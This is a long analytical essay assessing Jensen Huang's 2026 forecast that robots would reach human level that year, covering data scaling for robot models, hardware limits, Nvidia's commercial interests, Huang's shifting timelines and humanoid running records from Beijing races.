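| GEN-0, from the company Generalist | 270,000 | 31 |
| Human and robot data for GR00T 2, November 2026 | 436,500 | 50 |
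| GEN-1, also from Generalist | about 500,000 | 57 |

Generalist declared in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that robotics was "no longer limited by data". That is premature, because 57 years is less than a thousandth of 100,000 years. The collections also contain different kinds of data. The data behind GR00T 2 includes about 403,000 hours of video that people recorded from their own point of view, but only 23,500 hours of robots being controlled remotely. Nvidia therefore had about 2.7 years of data on the narrow measure that Goldberg used.

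More seriously, the estimate assumes robots must learn everything from robot data. A vision-language-action model is built on a vision-language model, whose training already covers what cups look like and that people drink from them. Robots still need data on movement, but nobody knows how much. It could be far less than 100,000 years' worth, since people manage with about 20 years of experience.

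Goldberg also doubted that video could fill the gap, because precise finger movements are hard to extract from flat images. The evidence partly contradicts him. Zheng and colleagues used ordinary software to estimate hand positions from head-mounted cameras. The estimates were noisy, but pretraining on them raised average task completion by more than 55% over a robot with no pretraining. *HumanScale* (2026) compared human video with recordings from real robots as pretraining material and found that the human video could produce better results.

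Even the full 100,000 years of data might not take long to collect. Generalist went from 270,000 to 500,000 hours in the five months between GEN-0 and GEN-1, a doubling time of roughly 5.6 months. At that rate, getting from 57 years to 100,000 would take about 11 more doublings, or five years. Two data points are a poor basis for a trend, and collecting human experience on that scale would require as many people wearing cameras as live in a small country. Still, the calculation gives a date around 2031, about five years later than Huang forecast but much closer to his forecast than to Goldberg's joke.

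Goldberg's solution is to use conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough to put to work early, and then to learn from what they do on the job. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. He has a commercial interest in this approach, as Huang has in selling the chips for simulation. The robots also got most of their practice at one kind of work, and general-purpose robots need variety.

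### Does more data bring steady progress?

The best support for the claim that progress will continue comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance changes as its training data grows. If these laws hold for robots, further progress requires money and effort but not a new idea.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human video. They measured each model's error in predicting human hand movements and fitted a curve:

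L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

Here L is the error and D is the amount of video. The paper gives D in hours, but that would make the error negative, so the unit must be thousands of hours. The fit is almost perfect (R² = 0.998). The average task score on a real robot also rose, from 0.30 to 0.71. The five tasks were rolling a shirt, separating a card from a deck, using tongs, unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid with a syringe. The scores include partial credit, so 0.71 doesn't mean that the robot succeeded 71% of the time. For example, picking up a single card and then failing to file it earned half a point.

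Other teams found the same pattern. *HumanScale* reports that error fell steadily between 100 and 5,000 hours, and *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) that success on a set of simulated tasks rose in proportion to the logarithm of the hours. *EgoVerse* (2026) reports that eight hours of varied human video did little unless combined with recordings of people doing the robot's own tasks in matching conditions. Zheng and colleagues likewise needed a small set of matched human and robot recordings before their robot could learn a new task from one robot demonstration. That set included only four hours of robot data, so this requirement isn't hard to meet.

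So robot models improve predictably with more data, at least within the tested range. But because the law is logarithmic, each equal improvement requires multiplying the data by the same factor. An improvement that first takes 900 extra hours of data (from 100 to 1,000) later takes 90,000 (from 10,000 to 100,000). Progress stays steady only if data keeps growing exponentially. In 2026 it did, since Nvidia used about 19 times as much human video for GR00T 2 as for *EgoScale*, nine months earlier.

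The curves also can't be used to predict when robots will match people. Extending the trend in the *EgoScale* task scores gives a perfect score at around 170,000 hours. Nvidia used more than that for GR00T 2, but according to Yi, the model's average progress on 72 real tasks rose from 50% to 70% as the amount of human video increased. The tasks were different and may have been harder, so this doesn't refute the law, but it does show that a trend across five tasks reveals little about performance on others. Taken literally, the error formula reaches zero at about three million hours, so the trend must flatten at some point, and Zheng and colleagues sensibly declined to extrapolate it.

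None of these curves measures rare failures, and a rise in average success from 50% to 70% does not show when robots will reach the 99.9% per step that long tasks need. Generalist reported that GEN-1 raised success on selected tasks from 64% to 99%, but according to The Robot Report, the company acknowledged that some jobs would need a higher rate.

### Are the bodies good enough?

This is the weakest premise, and Huang's own remarks about hands and touch are the main objection to it. Zheng and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia, also list the "limited capabilities of current dexterous hand hardware" among the obstacles to progress.

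One reply is that existing robots can do more every time their software improves. The jump from 0.30 to 0.71 in *EgoScale* came from extra video alone, on the same robot with the same hands. Pretraining on human video also helped a Unitree G1 with only three fingers on each hand. If better software can improve performance this much on the same hardware, the hardware wasn't the main limit on those tasks.

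That is a good reply for rolling shirts, but it doesn't show how far the improvement can go. Zheng and colleagues also fixed the robot's base and torso in place for their main tests, so it didn't have to keep its balance or walk to the table. Robot bodies are probably good enough for many useful tasks, but not for everything a person does.

### "This year" or "soon"

If all four premises are true, robots have a general brain, as much data as they need, steady progress and adequate bodies. It follows that they will reach human level, and probably soon, but not necessarily by 31 December 2026, because none of the premises is about how far they still had to go in January. Huang needed a fifth premise, that the remaining distance was less than one year's progress, and no account of his remarks includes a reason to believe it.

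His other statements suggest a longer wait. In January 2025 he expected "very rapid breakthroughs" in general robotics over "the next several years", so his timescale shrank from several years to one within 12 months. Fortune attributed to Huang the keynote line that the ChatGPT moment was "nearly here", but in Rev's transcript the line is part of a video's narration. He may have recorded the narration himself, since Nvidia's transcript of his March 2026 keynote (2026) credits him with narrating similar videos. Either way, Nvidia gave an audience of thousands a more cautious forecast than he gave reporters the next day.

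Self-driving cars are an even better guide, because Huang presented them as proof that the method works. Nvidia had been working on them for eight years, with a team of several thousand people, and expected its first car on the road in early 2026. The car only had to steer, brake and accelerate, and examples of driving were easy to collect. Even so, Nvidia spent six or seven years building a second, conventional driving system as a safeguard. Robot makers should be faster because they can reuse much of what Nvidia learned, but they would have to be far faster to finish by December.

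The argument is stronger on the single-skill reading. Simulation works well for whole-body movement, which depends little on fingers or touch, so it was reasonable to expect robots to overtake people at some skill of this kind within the year. On the broad-ability reading, the argument supports at most the claim that such robots will arrive soon. The in-service reading requires further steps that the premises don't cover. Fortune's Sharon Goldman pointed to the work of combining hardware, software, sensors and safety systems at an acceptable cost, and doubted that faster progress in AI would be enough to complete it.

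GR00T 2 is the best evidence for a general robot brain among Nvidia's products. In November, Foxconn was applying it to server manufacturing, while Siemens was still evaluating it. Yi reported that Nvidia planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers a developer needs to run it, in December 2026, which would give other robot makers at most a month to use them before the year ended.

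## How the forecast was received, and Nvidia's record and interests

Most commentary on Huang's forecast in January 2026 was sceptical, though hardly anyone disputed his date directly. The easiest objection was the state of the robots on show at CES. TechSpot described humanoids that strolled, stumbled or stood still beside "hopeful creators", and wrote that several demonstrations near the question session showed how unfinished the field still looked.

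That is probably a fair description of the average robot at the show, but one excellent robot would be enough to fulfill the forecast under the single-skill or broad-ability reading, and a company that had one in its laboratory didn't have to bring it to Las Vegas. The show was better evidence about the in-service reading, because exhibitors had good reason to bring any robot they could sell.

Scientific American questioned whether the robots were useful and reported that some of their builders saw the spectacle as a distraction. Robert Playter, chief executive of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, told a panel that his company had been doing "YouTube-video parkour" ten years earlier and that "the hard stuff is useful work." Scientific American interpreted this as jobs in fields such as construction, logistics and mining, where tasks are repetitive and labour is expensive enough for a robot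 to pay for itself.

Playter's remark gives reason to doubt that athletic robots are a sign that capable robot workers will soon follow. Huang expected whole-body movement to reach human level first, followed by grasping and dexterity. But robots had been performing acrobatics for a decade, and getting them to do useful work was still the hard part.

Other speakers pointed out that people can't always tell what a robot will do, a problem that improving the three skills on Huang's list wouldn't solve. Mikell Taylor, director of robotics strategy at General Motors, had heard about a Zoox robotaxi that stopped at a Las Vegas crosswalk and stayed there, leaving pedestrians to guess what it would do next. A human driver would have waved them across. Carolina Parada of Google DeepMind said people would trust robots only if their thinking and motions were "transparent".

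One visitor told Scientific American that innovation was happening but that "it's just being overhyped", and compared the mood to the enthusiasm around 2010 for the Internet of Things, which meant connecting everyday objects to the internet. The comparison is partly favorable, because connected doorbells and thermostats did become common, though later and less dramatically than their promoters promised.

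### The objection to the human shape

Esteban Kolsky, an analyst at Constellation Research, called humanoid robots "the worst possible path we can take" and said they had many deficiencies, in a newsletter quoted in the firm's *Nvidia highlights its robotics momentum as Qualcomm makes its platform case* (2026).

TechSpot reported the forecast as one about humanoids, while Tom's Hardware reported it as one about robots in general. If Kolsky is right, only TechSpot's version becomes less likely. A wheeled base with two good arms avoids the problem of balance and could still do most household chores. But Huang said in October 2026 that a robot entering a home would probably use the tools already there, as the Chinese outlet Huxiu reported. That is a good argument for giving robots hands, but a weaker one for giving them legs. Researchers hadn't settled the matter by November, when AIhub (2026)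 asked a panel of AI experts whether humanoids were the future of robotics.

### Playter's later dates

None of the coverage quotes a roboticist who endorsed or rejected "this year" outright. The most specific support came from Nvidia's own Rev Lebaredian, who said the industry now had its core ingredient, the "robot brain". Hum Urdu described a "widespread conviction in the industry" that AI was about to move from screens into the physical world, but someone could believe that without expecting human-level robots before 2035.

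Playter came closest to offering a rival forecast. According to The Gentle Light, which summarised a news report from the show, he expected factories to start using his company's robots between 2028 and 2030, and consumers to get them later. Hum Urdu reported that affordable home models would follow about five years after the factory robots, which suggests roughly 2033 to 2035.

Playter's dates are for robots in use, so they directly contradict Huang only on the in-service reading. On the single-skill reading, both men could be right, since a robot might outrun people in 2026 and start work in 2029. The broad-ability reading is harder to reconcile with a two-to-four-year wait, because a factory owner would immediately want a robot that did most physical tasks as fast and reliably as a person. Production, safety approval and price might delay its use until 2028, but a delay until 2030 would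 suggest the robot wasn't ready.

### Does selling to robot makers make Huang a better forecaster?

One reason to believe Huang is that Nvidia deals with so much of the robot industry that he may have seen what outsiders couldn't. Constellation Research reported that his keynote featured machines from Boston Dynamics, Caterpillar, Franka Robots, Humanoid, LG Electronics and NEURA Robotics that run on Nvidia technology. In March 2026, Nvidia listed AGIBOT, Agility, FANUC, Figure and KUKA among the companies building on its platform.

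How much Nvidia can learn about a customer's product depends on what the customer buys. Nvidia sells three kinds of computer for physical AI: one to train a model, one to test it in simulation, and one to go inside the robot or car. In a March 2026 interview on All-In, an investors' podcast, Huang said that Tesla buys only the training computers for its cars. Nvidia can learn from those sales how much computing Tesla wants, but very little about how well the finished product works.

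Huang also said in the interview that Nvidia works with every AI company but that "they never show me what they're building". He was answering a question about customers that design rival chips, and a small robot maker may well be more open with him. The remark is still surprising, because his contacts are supposed to make him a good forecaster.

Nvidia has other ways to find out how well robots work. Michael Parekh (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report in his newsletter, wrote that Nvidia's staff use robots from the Chinese makers AgiBot, Unitree and Fourier in its laboratories to run experiments and collect data. Nvidia has also invested in Figure, Skild AI, Field AI and NEURA Robotics, and investors often see more of a company's work than its suppliers do.

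But Huang sees the demand for computing most clearly. In May 2026, in the Milken Institute conversation *Leading in the Age of AI*, he explained why Nvidia had backed cloud companies such as CoreWeave. He called Nvidia "a highly informed investor" because it could see the demand and the business coming their way. With robots, strong demand for computing doesn't necessarily indicate progress, because a company may order more training computers precisely when its robot doesn't work yet.

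The opposite argument is that Huang's forecast should be given less weight because he profits when people believe it. TechSpot made this point in January, noting that Nvidia's success was "tightly bound" to progress in robotic intelligence and simulation. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia sells the Jetson Thor, a developer kit for robot "brains", for $3,499. Constellation Research put the price of the newer Jetson T4000 module at $1,999 each for orders of 1,000.

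Nvidia also faces competition from Qualcomm, which announced a processor for humanoids at the same CES and named Figure as a partner, although Figure is on Nvidia's list too. A developer who expects capable robots within months has to choose a supplier now, and Nvidia wants to be that supplier.

Huang's optimism can also help robot makers raise money. He told the Milken Institute audience that for every dollar Nvidia put into a cloud company, the company had to raise another nine from other investors, and that Nvidia's backing gave those investors confidence. If a confident forecast gives robot investors similar confidence, robot makers will spend some of the money they raise on Nvidia's computers.

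Nvidia's interests are a good reason not to take "this year" on trust, but they don't show that the forecast was wrong. They also explain less of the forecast than they seem to. "Soon" would have served those interests well enough, and nobody could have checked it, while a date less than 12 months away risks embarrassment. Huang had the same interests in March, when he gave a much longer timescale.

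Playter is a more useful comparison. He sells robots, so he too gains if customers expect a lot from them. But he also has to deliver them, which gives him a reason to avoid dates he can't meet, and he is closer than Huang to the practical problems that keep robots from doing useful work. His later dates therefore deserve more weight than Huang's, at least for the in-service reading.

Huang's general record does little to change this. At the end of the Milken Institute conversation, his interviewer, Becky Quick of CNBC, said he tended to under-promise, and he replied that "most of my predictions have been right", to laughter. His great success was to invest early in chips for deep learning, which is excellent evidence of his judgement about computing but weaker evidence of his judgement about robot hands. Moments earlier he had said that AI had led him to raise his expectations of what people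 could do by about 100 times, a habit that may be useful for an executive but is bad for setting dates.

### What physical AI earned Nvidia

In the last quarter it reported before CES, Nvidia listed $592 million of automotive revenue under the heading "Automotive and Robotics", about 1% of its total revenue of $57.0 billion.

Huang's own figures for physical AI are much larger, and they don't quite agree with one another:

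| When he or the press gave the figure | Physical AI revenue |
|---|---|
| March 2026, Huang | Approaching $10 billion a year |
| August 2026, the Wall Street Journal | About $10 billion a year |
| October 2026, Huang | $5 billion the year before last, over $10 billion last year, and $10 billion in the first half of this year |

The March figure comes from BlockBeats' *Huang Renxun's latest podcast transcript* (2026), an edited version of the All-In interview. Parekh relayed the August figure, and Huxiu reported the October figures from the investment podcast BG2. If revenue passed $10 billion last year, it wasn't still "approaching" that level in March. Nvidia's financial year ends in January, so "last year" can mean two different periods, which may explain part of the confusion. Huang may also have been rounding freely in conversation.

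The share of total revenue is therefore uncertain. Parekh compared the $10 billion with roughly $303 billion of revenue over the previous 12 months, which gives 3.3%. Doubling Huang's first-half figure to $20 billion would give 6.6%, but this is probably too high because the rest of Nvidia was also growing quickly.

None of these figures covers robots alone, let alone humanoids. On BG2, Huang defined physical AI as AI that interacts with the physical world in some way, and his examples included robots, cars, CT scanners, ultrasound machines, imaging radar, 5G networks and satellites. Automotive revenue in the last quarter reported before CES was equivalent to only about $2.4 billion a year, so most of the $10 billion must be reported under other headings. Much of it presumably comes from data-centre equipment that customers buy to train and test their models.

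Robots would need to sell in huge numbers to add much to Nvidia's revenue. A million robots, each with a $1,999 module, would bring in about $2 billion, or less than 1% of that $303 billion. In January, the appeal of robotics to Nvidia was future growth. Gizmodo reported that Huang told shareholders in 2025 that AI and robotics together were a "multi-trillion-dollar growth opportunity".

His expectations for revenue were oddly modest for someone who thought human-level robots were months away. The Wall Street Journal reported that he expected physical AI to grow tenfold within a decade, which is about 26% a year if it takes the full ten years. A robot that could do most of a person's physical work would surely sell faster than that. In October he said that $100 billion had been too low because revenue was growing quickly, but he didn't point to anything new that a robot could do.

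### From "around the corner" to "three to five years"

Huang made at least seven relevant statements between January 2025 and October 2026.

| Date | Occasion | Statement | Timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | CES | The ChatGPT moment for general robotics is "just around the corner" | Breakthroughs over "the next several years" |
| March 2025 | GTC, Nvidia's developer conference | Humanoids wandering around are "a few-years-away problem" | Before March 2030 |
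| 5 January 2026 | CES keynote and press release | The moment is "nearly here" in the keynote and "here" in the release | Now, or very soon |
| 6 January 2026 | CES question session | Robots will reach human level "this year" | By 31 December 2026 |
| 19 March 2026 | All-In interview | Reasonable products will take "three years to five years" | 2029 to 2031 |
| June 2026 | Computex, a trade show in Taipei | "Every edge device will become autonomous" | None |
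| 21 October 2026 | GTC in Berlin | A new reference humanoid for developers is on its way | Early 2027 |

Huang's remarks about a ChatGPT moment are hard to test, and they aren't really forecasts of human-level ability. As Fortune pointed out, the kind of model behind ChatGPT had existed for several years before ChatGPT became famous. The change was that people had a product they found easy to use. A robot could have a similar moment by being cheap and charming, even if it folded shirts very slowly. *CES 2025* (Dudley-Nicholson, 2025) reported the first of these remarks, and according to Huxiu, Huang had said several times by October 2026 that the moment had arrived.

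The March 2025 remark is a clearer forecast. When reporters asked Huang what would show that AI was everywhere, he said it would be humanoid robots wandering around. Nellis of Reuters quoted him as saying this was "not five-years-away problem". Tech.co left out the "not", so its sentence gives two contradictory timescales, but its headline conveys the correct meaning.

Huang's January 2026 forecast shortened his timeline to less than a year, but by March he had lengthened it again. Jason Calacanis, one of All-In's hosts, asked him how close robots were to being "in our lives" as chefs, nurses or housekeepers. Huang replied that technology never takes more than two or three cycles to get from a "high functioning existence proof" to "reasonable products", which he said meant three to five years. After that, he said, there would be robots "all over the place". The press release for GTC that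 week quoted him as saying that "physical AI has arrived".

Huang may have quietly given up on 2026, or he may have been answering a different question. Somebody at CES had asked about ability, while Calacanis asked about daily life. Huang may have thought that robots would show the ability in 2026 and that products would follow. His phrase "existence proof" fits this second interpretation, since a single robot would be enough to show that something is possible.

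On either interpretation, Huang's comments no longer supported the in-service reading within eleven weeks of CES. If reasonable products were at least three years away, customers weren't going to get robots that did a person's work as fast as a person by December, unless he was thinking only of homes. The single-skill reading remained possible, and so did the broad-ability reading, though only if the existence proof was going to be a machine that could do nearly everything.

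The rule about cycles is doubtful too. Huang didn't say how long a cycle lasts or give examples, and Nvidia had already spent eight years on self-driving cars before its first one was due on the road. In the same interview he looked forward to steering a robot around his house while he was away on business, which would be teleoperation rather than autonomy.

Huang made no comparable forecast in his reported summer remarks. At Computex in June he spoke of devices at the "edge", meaning computers outside data centres, and James (2026) described in *Jensen Huang says 'every edge device will become autonomous'* how Huang tied the cloud, the PC, the car and the humanoid to one blueprint. In July, according to Parekh, Huang asked why, if AI could generate a video of a hand picking up a glass, "can't I cause a robot to do the same?"

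By autumn, Nvidia's own humanoid projects were scheduled for 2027, after Huang's deadline. National Business Daily (2026), a Chinese newspaper, reported from Berlin that Agile Robots would supply the new reference humanoid in the first quarter of 2027, with Nvidia's computer and software installed. Huang expected it to be an excellent starting point for developers. In August, Park (2026) had reported on the Korean site iNews24 that Nvidia and LG were aiming to unveil a two-legged humanoid in the same quarter. Another company could still have built a human-level robot in 2026, but these plans give no sign that Nvidia expected one.

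Huang kept repeating that the ChatGPT moment had come, but moved his forecast for useful products to about 2029 at the earliest. He doesn't seem to have repeated or withdrawn the "this year" forecast after CES.

### Deepu Talla in Seoul

On 9 November 2026, Deepu Talla, Nvidia's head of robotics, told reporters in Seoul which kinds of robot were ready for commercial use and which weren't, Kwon reported. This was the most direct assessment from inside Nvidia.

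Talla used the 100 metres at the 1988 Seoul Olympics as a comparison. To qualify for a chance at gold, he said, a sprinter has to run the race in about ten seconds. He said self-driving cars and autonomous mobile robots, which are wheeled and carry goods around factories and warehouses, had reached the equivalent of that standard. They were good enough for early commercial use in particular places, though they didn't work perfectly everywhere.

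He gave two examples. Tesla's driving system could now go three to five hours without the driver stepping in, though it needed more time to cope with different cities and satisfy regulators. Factories and warehouses had added about ten times as many mobile robots over the past year as in the year before. Talla also thought that robot arms that pick up and move objects and cameras that use AI to spot hazards were ready for early commercial use.

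Talla said that general-purpose humanoids could not yet do extremely precise work with five fingers because the robot's brain "has not yet reached that level", and that getting there would take much more research and innovation.

Talla's remarks are strong evidence against the broad-ability reading, partly because he had a strong incentive to present the brain as finished. His job is to sell robot technology, and Nvidia announced GR00T 2, its most capable robot model, on the same day. His remarks don't affect the single-skill reading, since a robot can run without using its fingers.

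Talla also gave a different explanation for the difficulty. In January, Huang had blamed motors, the construction of hands and the missing sense of touch, while Lebaredian said the brain was already available. Ten months later, Talla said the brain itself fell short in precise work. The explanations are compatible, because a hand without touch gives a model little to learn from. But if Talla is right, a better hand alone would not have made the forecast come true.

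At the same briefing he named five hurdles to mass deployment: accuracy across tasks, reliability under repetition, safety, economics and people's unease around robots. Failing to clear them wouldn't refute Huang's forecast, because a human-level robot could exist long before anyone deployed a million. But the first two are part of what "human-level" means on the broad-ability reading. The last resembles the worry about trust that Taylor and Parada had raised in January.

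Talla mainly proposed testing robots in digital twins, detailed virtual copies of factories, before letting the robots near people and equipment on a real production line. He said that small companies and research institutes could build on Nvidia's open models with their own data and about 10% to 20% additional computing. In his keynote that day, which Kwon also covered, he said that Nvidia supplies the core technology instead of building robots itself, and gave the example of a project with Doosan to polish car doors. He said that even this single task was hard to automate because it required precision.

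## Walking, running and balance

Jensen Huang expected robots to reach human level first in whole-body movement, and in 2026 they went well past it at running. On 26 August a humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. It then crashed into a padded barrier, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026).

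### How a robot learns to run

Robots now usually learn to run by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, in a simulator. Huaxing Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Push the Limit*, describe the process for a 1.8-metre humanoid from the Chinese company Noetix Robotics:

1. The simulator runs 32,768 copies of the robot at once, in attempts of up to 20 seconds.
2. Fifty times a second, a neural network takes in the commanded speed and recent readings from the joints and balance sensors. It outputs a target angle for each of the robot's 17 joints.
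3. A program scores every step.
4. After about 15 hours on eight graphics cards, the team copies the network to the real robot without further training.

The score is called the reward. A simplified version, with the team's own weights, is

r = 5S + U − C − 0.005P²

S rewards matching the commanded speed. It equals exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the difference between the actual and commanded speed in metres per second, so it is 1 for a perfect match and about 0.37 when the robot is off by half a metre per second. U rewards balance and is highest when the torso is upright. C penalizes contact by any body part other than the feet, as in a fall. P is motor power, so the last term discourages wasted energy. The full reward has 21 such terms, plus a score for how closely the gait resembles recordings of people.

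A fall also ends the attempt, so the robot loses all the reward it could still have earned. This deterrent fails if the penalties outweigh the rewards, because the robot then gets the best total by falling immediately. Huaxing Huang and colleagues encountered a version of this problem and fixed it by never letting the gait score go below zero.

Training can also produce movements that nobody planned. Engineers at the Beijing company X-Humanoid designed a humanlike arm swing for their small robot Tien Kung Omni, but the robot learned to sprint with its hands in front of its face. A developer explained in Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) that swinging the arms quickly overheats the shoulder joints and wastes energy.

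Developers vary the simulated friction for running as they do for grasping, and also vary the robot's mass and give it random pushes. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) gives typical ranges for a 33 kg Unitree G1. Friction varies from 0.3 to 1.0, the torso gains up to 3 kg or loses up to 1 kg, and every five seconds a push changes the robot's speed by up to 0.5 m/s in each direction. *Chasing Autonomy* (2026) reports that varying friction and motor settings helped a great deal in getting a real robot to run fast.

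The Noetix robot, lightened from 70 to 60 kg, ran 100 metres in 14 seconds on an athletics track. Its hip and knee motors were working at about 99% of their limit, which left little strength for recovering from a stumble. In simulation, it recovered from every push while running at 5.5 m/s, but at 6.5 m/s it recovered from only 56% of backward pushes and 72% of sideways ones.

### The Beijing half-marathon

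The humanoid half-marathon in Beijing on 19 April 2026 is the most informative race, because the organizers recorded which robots people were steering. Lightning, a robot from the phone maker Honor, won, running the 21.1 km autonomously in 50 minutes 26 seconds. Jacob Kiplimo had set the human record of 57:20 a month earlier (Global Times, *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'*, 2026).

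Another Lightning, a remote-controlled one, finished faster, in 48:19, according to CGTN (2026). The rules multiplied remote-controlled robots' times by 1.2, which raised its time to 57:59, so the autonomous robot won.

"Autonomous" had a fairly narrow meaning here. Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) reported that the robots followed a rehearsed route that developers had mapped in advance, with support crews behind them. Alan Fern, who trains two-legged robots at Oregon State University, compared this to a car that can keep to its lane. The humans ran on a parallel track, so the robots didn't have to avoid them. Li Wenyao (2026) reported on the Chinese site Huanqiu that staff could intervene with an autonomous robot in only four situations. The winner hit a railing metres from the finish and handlers had to stand it up again, according to The Standard's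 *Humanoid robots race past humans in Beijing half marathon showing rapid advances* (2026).

How many times the winner changed batteries is harder to establish. Yang (2025), in *Stricter race rules planned for second robot half-marathon*, reported that the organizers had raised the penalties for changing batteries or replacing a robot during the race. A judge followed each robot in a golf cart and recorded any swaps, but the Beijing government's official announcement of the result, *Who is Winner?* (2026), doesn't include the winner's count.

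Ji Chunhong (2026) reported in a Chinese popular science newspaper that 47 of the 102 teams finished, compared with 6 of 20 the year before. Eighteen of the finishers were autonomous and 29 were remote-controlled. About 38% of the entries ran autonomously, so roughly 46% of each group finished. These figures show no sign that remote control helped robots finish, though the stronger teams may have chosen autonomy.

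Much of the improvement came from hardware. Lightning's developer told PBS that the robot has legs about 95 cm long and a liquid-cooling system (*Humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon defeating the human world record*, 2026). Yanran Ding of the University of Michigan told Scientific American that motors could already manage short runs but that cooling limited long ones. Fern saw no scientific advance in the running and credited "good old-fashioned engineering and investment".

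### The August games

The sprint record came from the second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing from 22 to 26 August. People's Daily Online's *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026) reported 2,056 robots and 51 events. The table combines the half-marathon results with those from Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026) and the Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude*. Speeds are averages over the whole race.

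| Race | Best robot, 2025 | Best robot, 2026 | Men's world record | Robot speed, 2026 | Record speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s | 11.6 m/s | 10.4 m/s |
| 400 m | – | 38.15 s | 43.03 s | 10.5 m/s | 9.3 m/s |
| 1,500 m | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 3:26.00 | 10.6 m/s | 7.3 m/s |
| Half-marathon, autonomous | 2:40:42 (human help) | 50:26 | 57:20 | 7.0 m/s | 6.1 m/s |

X-Humanoid's Tiangong Ultra won the three shorter races. It held the same pace over 1,500 metres as over 400, while the fastest people run about a fifth slower over the longer distance. A robot doesn't tire as a person does, but its motors heat up and its battery runs down.

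All four robots in the 400-metre final beat the human record, and three of them were Honor Lightnings, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026). The first three finishers in the 1,500 metres also beat the human record for that distance.

The Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Underway in Beijing* reported that a Tiangong robot cleared 2.88 metres in a standing high jump, up from a best of 0.96 metres in 2025. The human record of 2.45 metres is for a jump with a run-up. If the judges measured height in the same way, the comparison favours the human, because a run-up helps.

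It is less clear whether the robots steered themselves. Live Science reported that more than 40% of the events required autonomy, but Humanoid.guide noted in *Tiangong Ultra runs 100 meters in 8.86 seconds in Beijing* that the Reuters report of that run didn't specify how the robot was controlled or timed. The sprint records therefore show what the robots' bodies and running controllers can do, but not that the robots steered without human help.

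AP reported that some of the sprinters gave off sparks afterwards, staff sprayed them with fire extinguishers, and almost all left on stretchers. Scott Walter, an analyst at the robotics investment fund RoboStrategy, told Live Science that the designers had removed hands, wrists and many other joints to save weight. He considered locomotion "mostly solved", but called the winners "barely humanoid" and said they couldn't stop without crashing.

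### Rough ground and stairs

Slower robots did much better at staying upright on difficult ground. In May, *SSR* (2026) reported a 1.3 km walk through an industrial park, over stairs, platforms and grassy slopes, in 40 minutes (0.54 m/s) without a misstep. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) estimates that a person crosses rough ground at about 0.7 m/s, so the *SSR* robot was perhaps three-quarters as fast, although the terrain was different. An older robot in that work walked at 0.079 m/s.

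Robots can be quick when they only have to handle stairs. *FastStair* (2026) reports a robot climbing 33 steps in 12 seconds, nearly three a second. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) reports ten successful stair climbs in ten attempts, and four minutes of continuous walking over several staircases without a fall.

*STEP* (2026) has the best success rate over a mix of obstacles. In 100 trials without human intervention, a robot completed 98 on 20 cm stairs, a 40 cm platform, a 70 cm gap, stepping stones, and smaller stairs that it climbed and descended backwards without seeing them. But controllers like these mostly handle leg movement, while a person or separate navigation software sets the direction and speed.

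A 98% success rate is excellent in a laboratory, but at that rate a household robot that used the stairs ten times a day would fail about once every five days. Reliability is also a problem on longer courses. In *RPL* (2026), a robot had to cross a 50-metre course of slopes, stairs and stepping stones in both directions, and a single misstep ended the trial. It succeeded six times out of ten, and its success rate was the same when it carried a 2 kg load.

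### Pushes and falls

Most push tests take place in simulation, where researchers can control the force exactly. *RecoverFormer* (2026) tested a simulated 35 kg robot with pushes lasting a tenth of a second. The robot always recovered from pushes of up to 100 newtons, and recovered more than 68% of the time at 250 to 300 newtons. A 300-newton push would change the robot's speed by about 0.9 m/s (300 N × 0.1 s ÷ 35 kg).

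Robots, like people, are less likely to fall when they can grab a handrail. *iGPC* (2026) gave robots two much harder pushes, apparently also in simulation, with 512 trials for each condition. When the pushes changed the robot's speed by 2.5 to 3 m/s, a robot that used only its legs fell in 40% of trials, and one that could grab a rail fell in 17%.

*ReLoco* (2026) reports kicks and pushes on a real robot:

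| Robot was | Usable trials | Stayed up | Fell and got up | Protective shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 47 | 5 | 34 | 8 |
| Walking | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Running | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The experimenters didn't control the force, and they were studying how the robot gets up, so they may well have kicked the standing robot hard enough to make sure it fell. The table therefore isn't evidence that standing is riskier than running. The average time to get up, only 2.6 seconds, is more useful. None of these experiments tested people with the same pushes, so they can't show whether robots balance as well as people.

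A fall rate for ordinary homes or workplaces, such as falls per thousand hours, would be far more useful, but no developer seems to have published one. There are only isolated cases, such as one in *HODAgent* (2026) in which a robot fell on its way to a seat beside a round table, ending the task.

The endurance runs are too short to provide the missing evidence on falls. Forty minutes without a fall shows, with 95% confidence, only that the robot falls less than about once every 13 minutes on similar ground. To show that a robot falls less than once in a month of eight-hour working days, a developer would need around 500 hours without a fall.

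### A clear track and a crowded room

Huang's forecast came true if it meant human-level ability in a single skill. When he spoke, the best humanoids were still far worse runners than the best people, but by 19 April one had beaten the human half-marathon record without a person steering it. Handlers picked it up, which counts slightly against the result, but the robot ran at record pace on its own legs.

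Rodney Brooks dismissed the race as a "stupid publicity stunt" and compared it to horses racing cars. That is a good objection to treating the result as important, but the single-skill reading doesn't require the skill to be useful. Brooks also told Scientific American that we can infer a good deal about a person's general competence when they run a half-marathon, but not about a robot's. That point matters more for the broad-ability reading.

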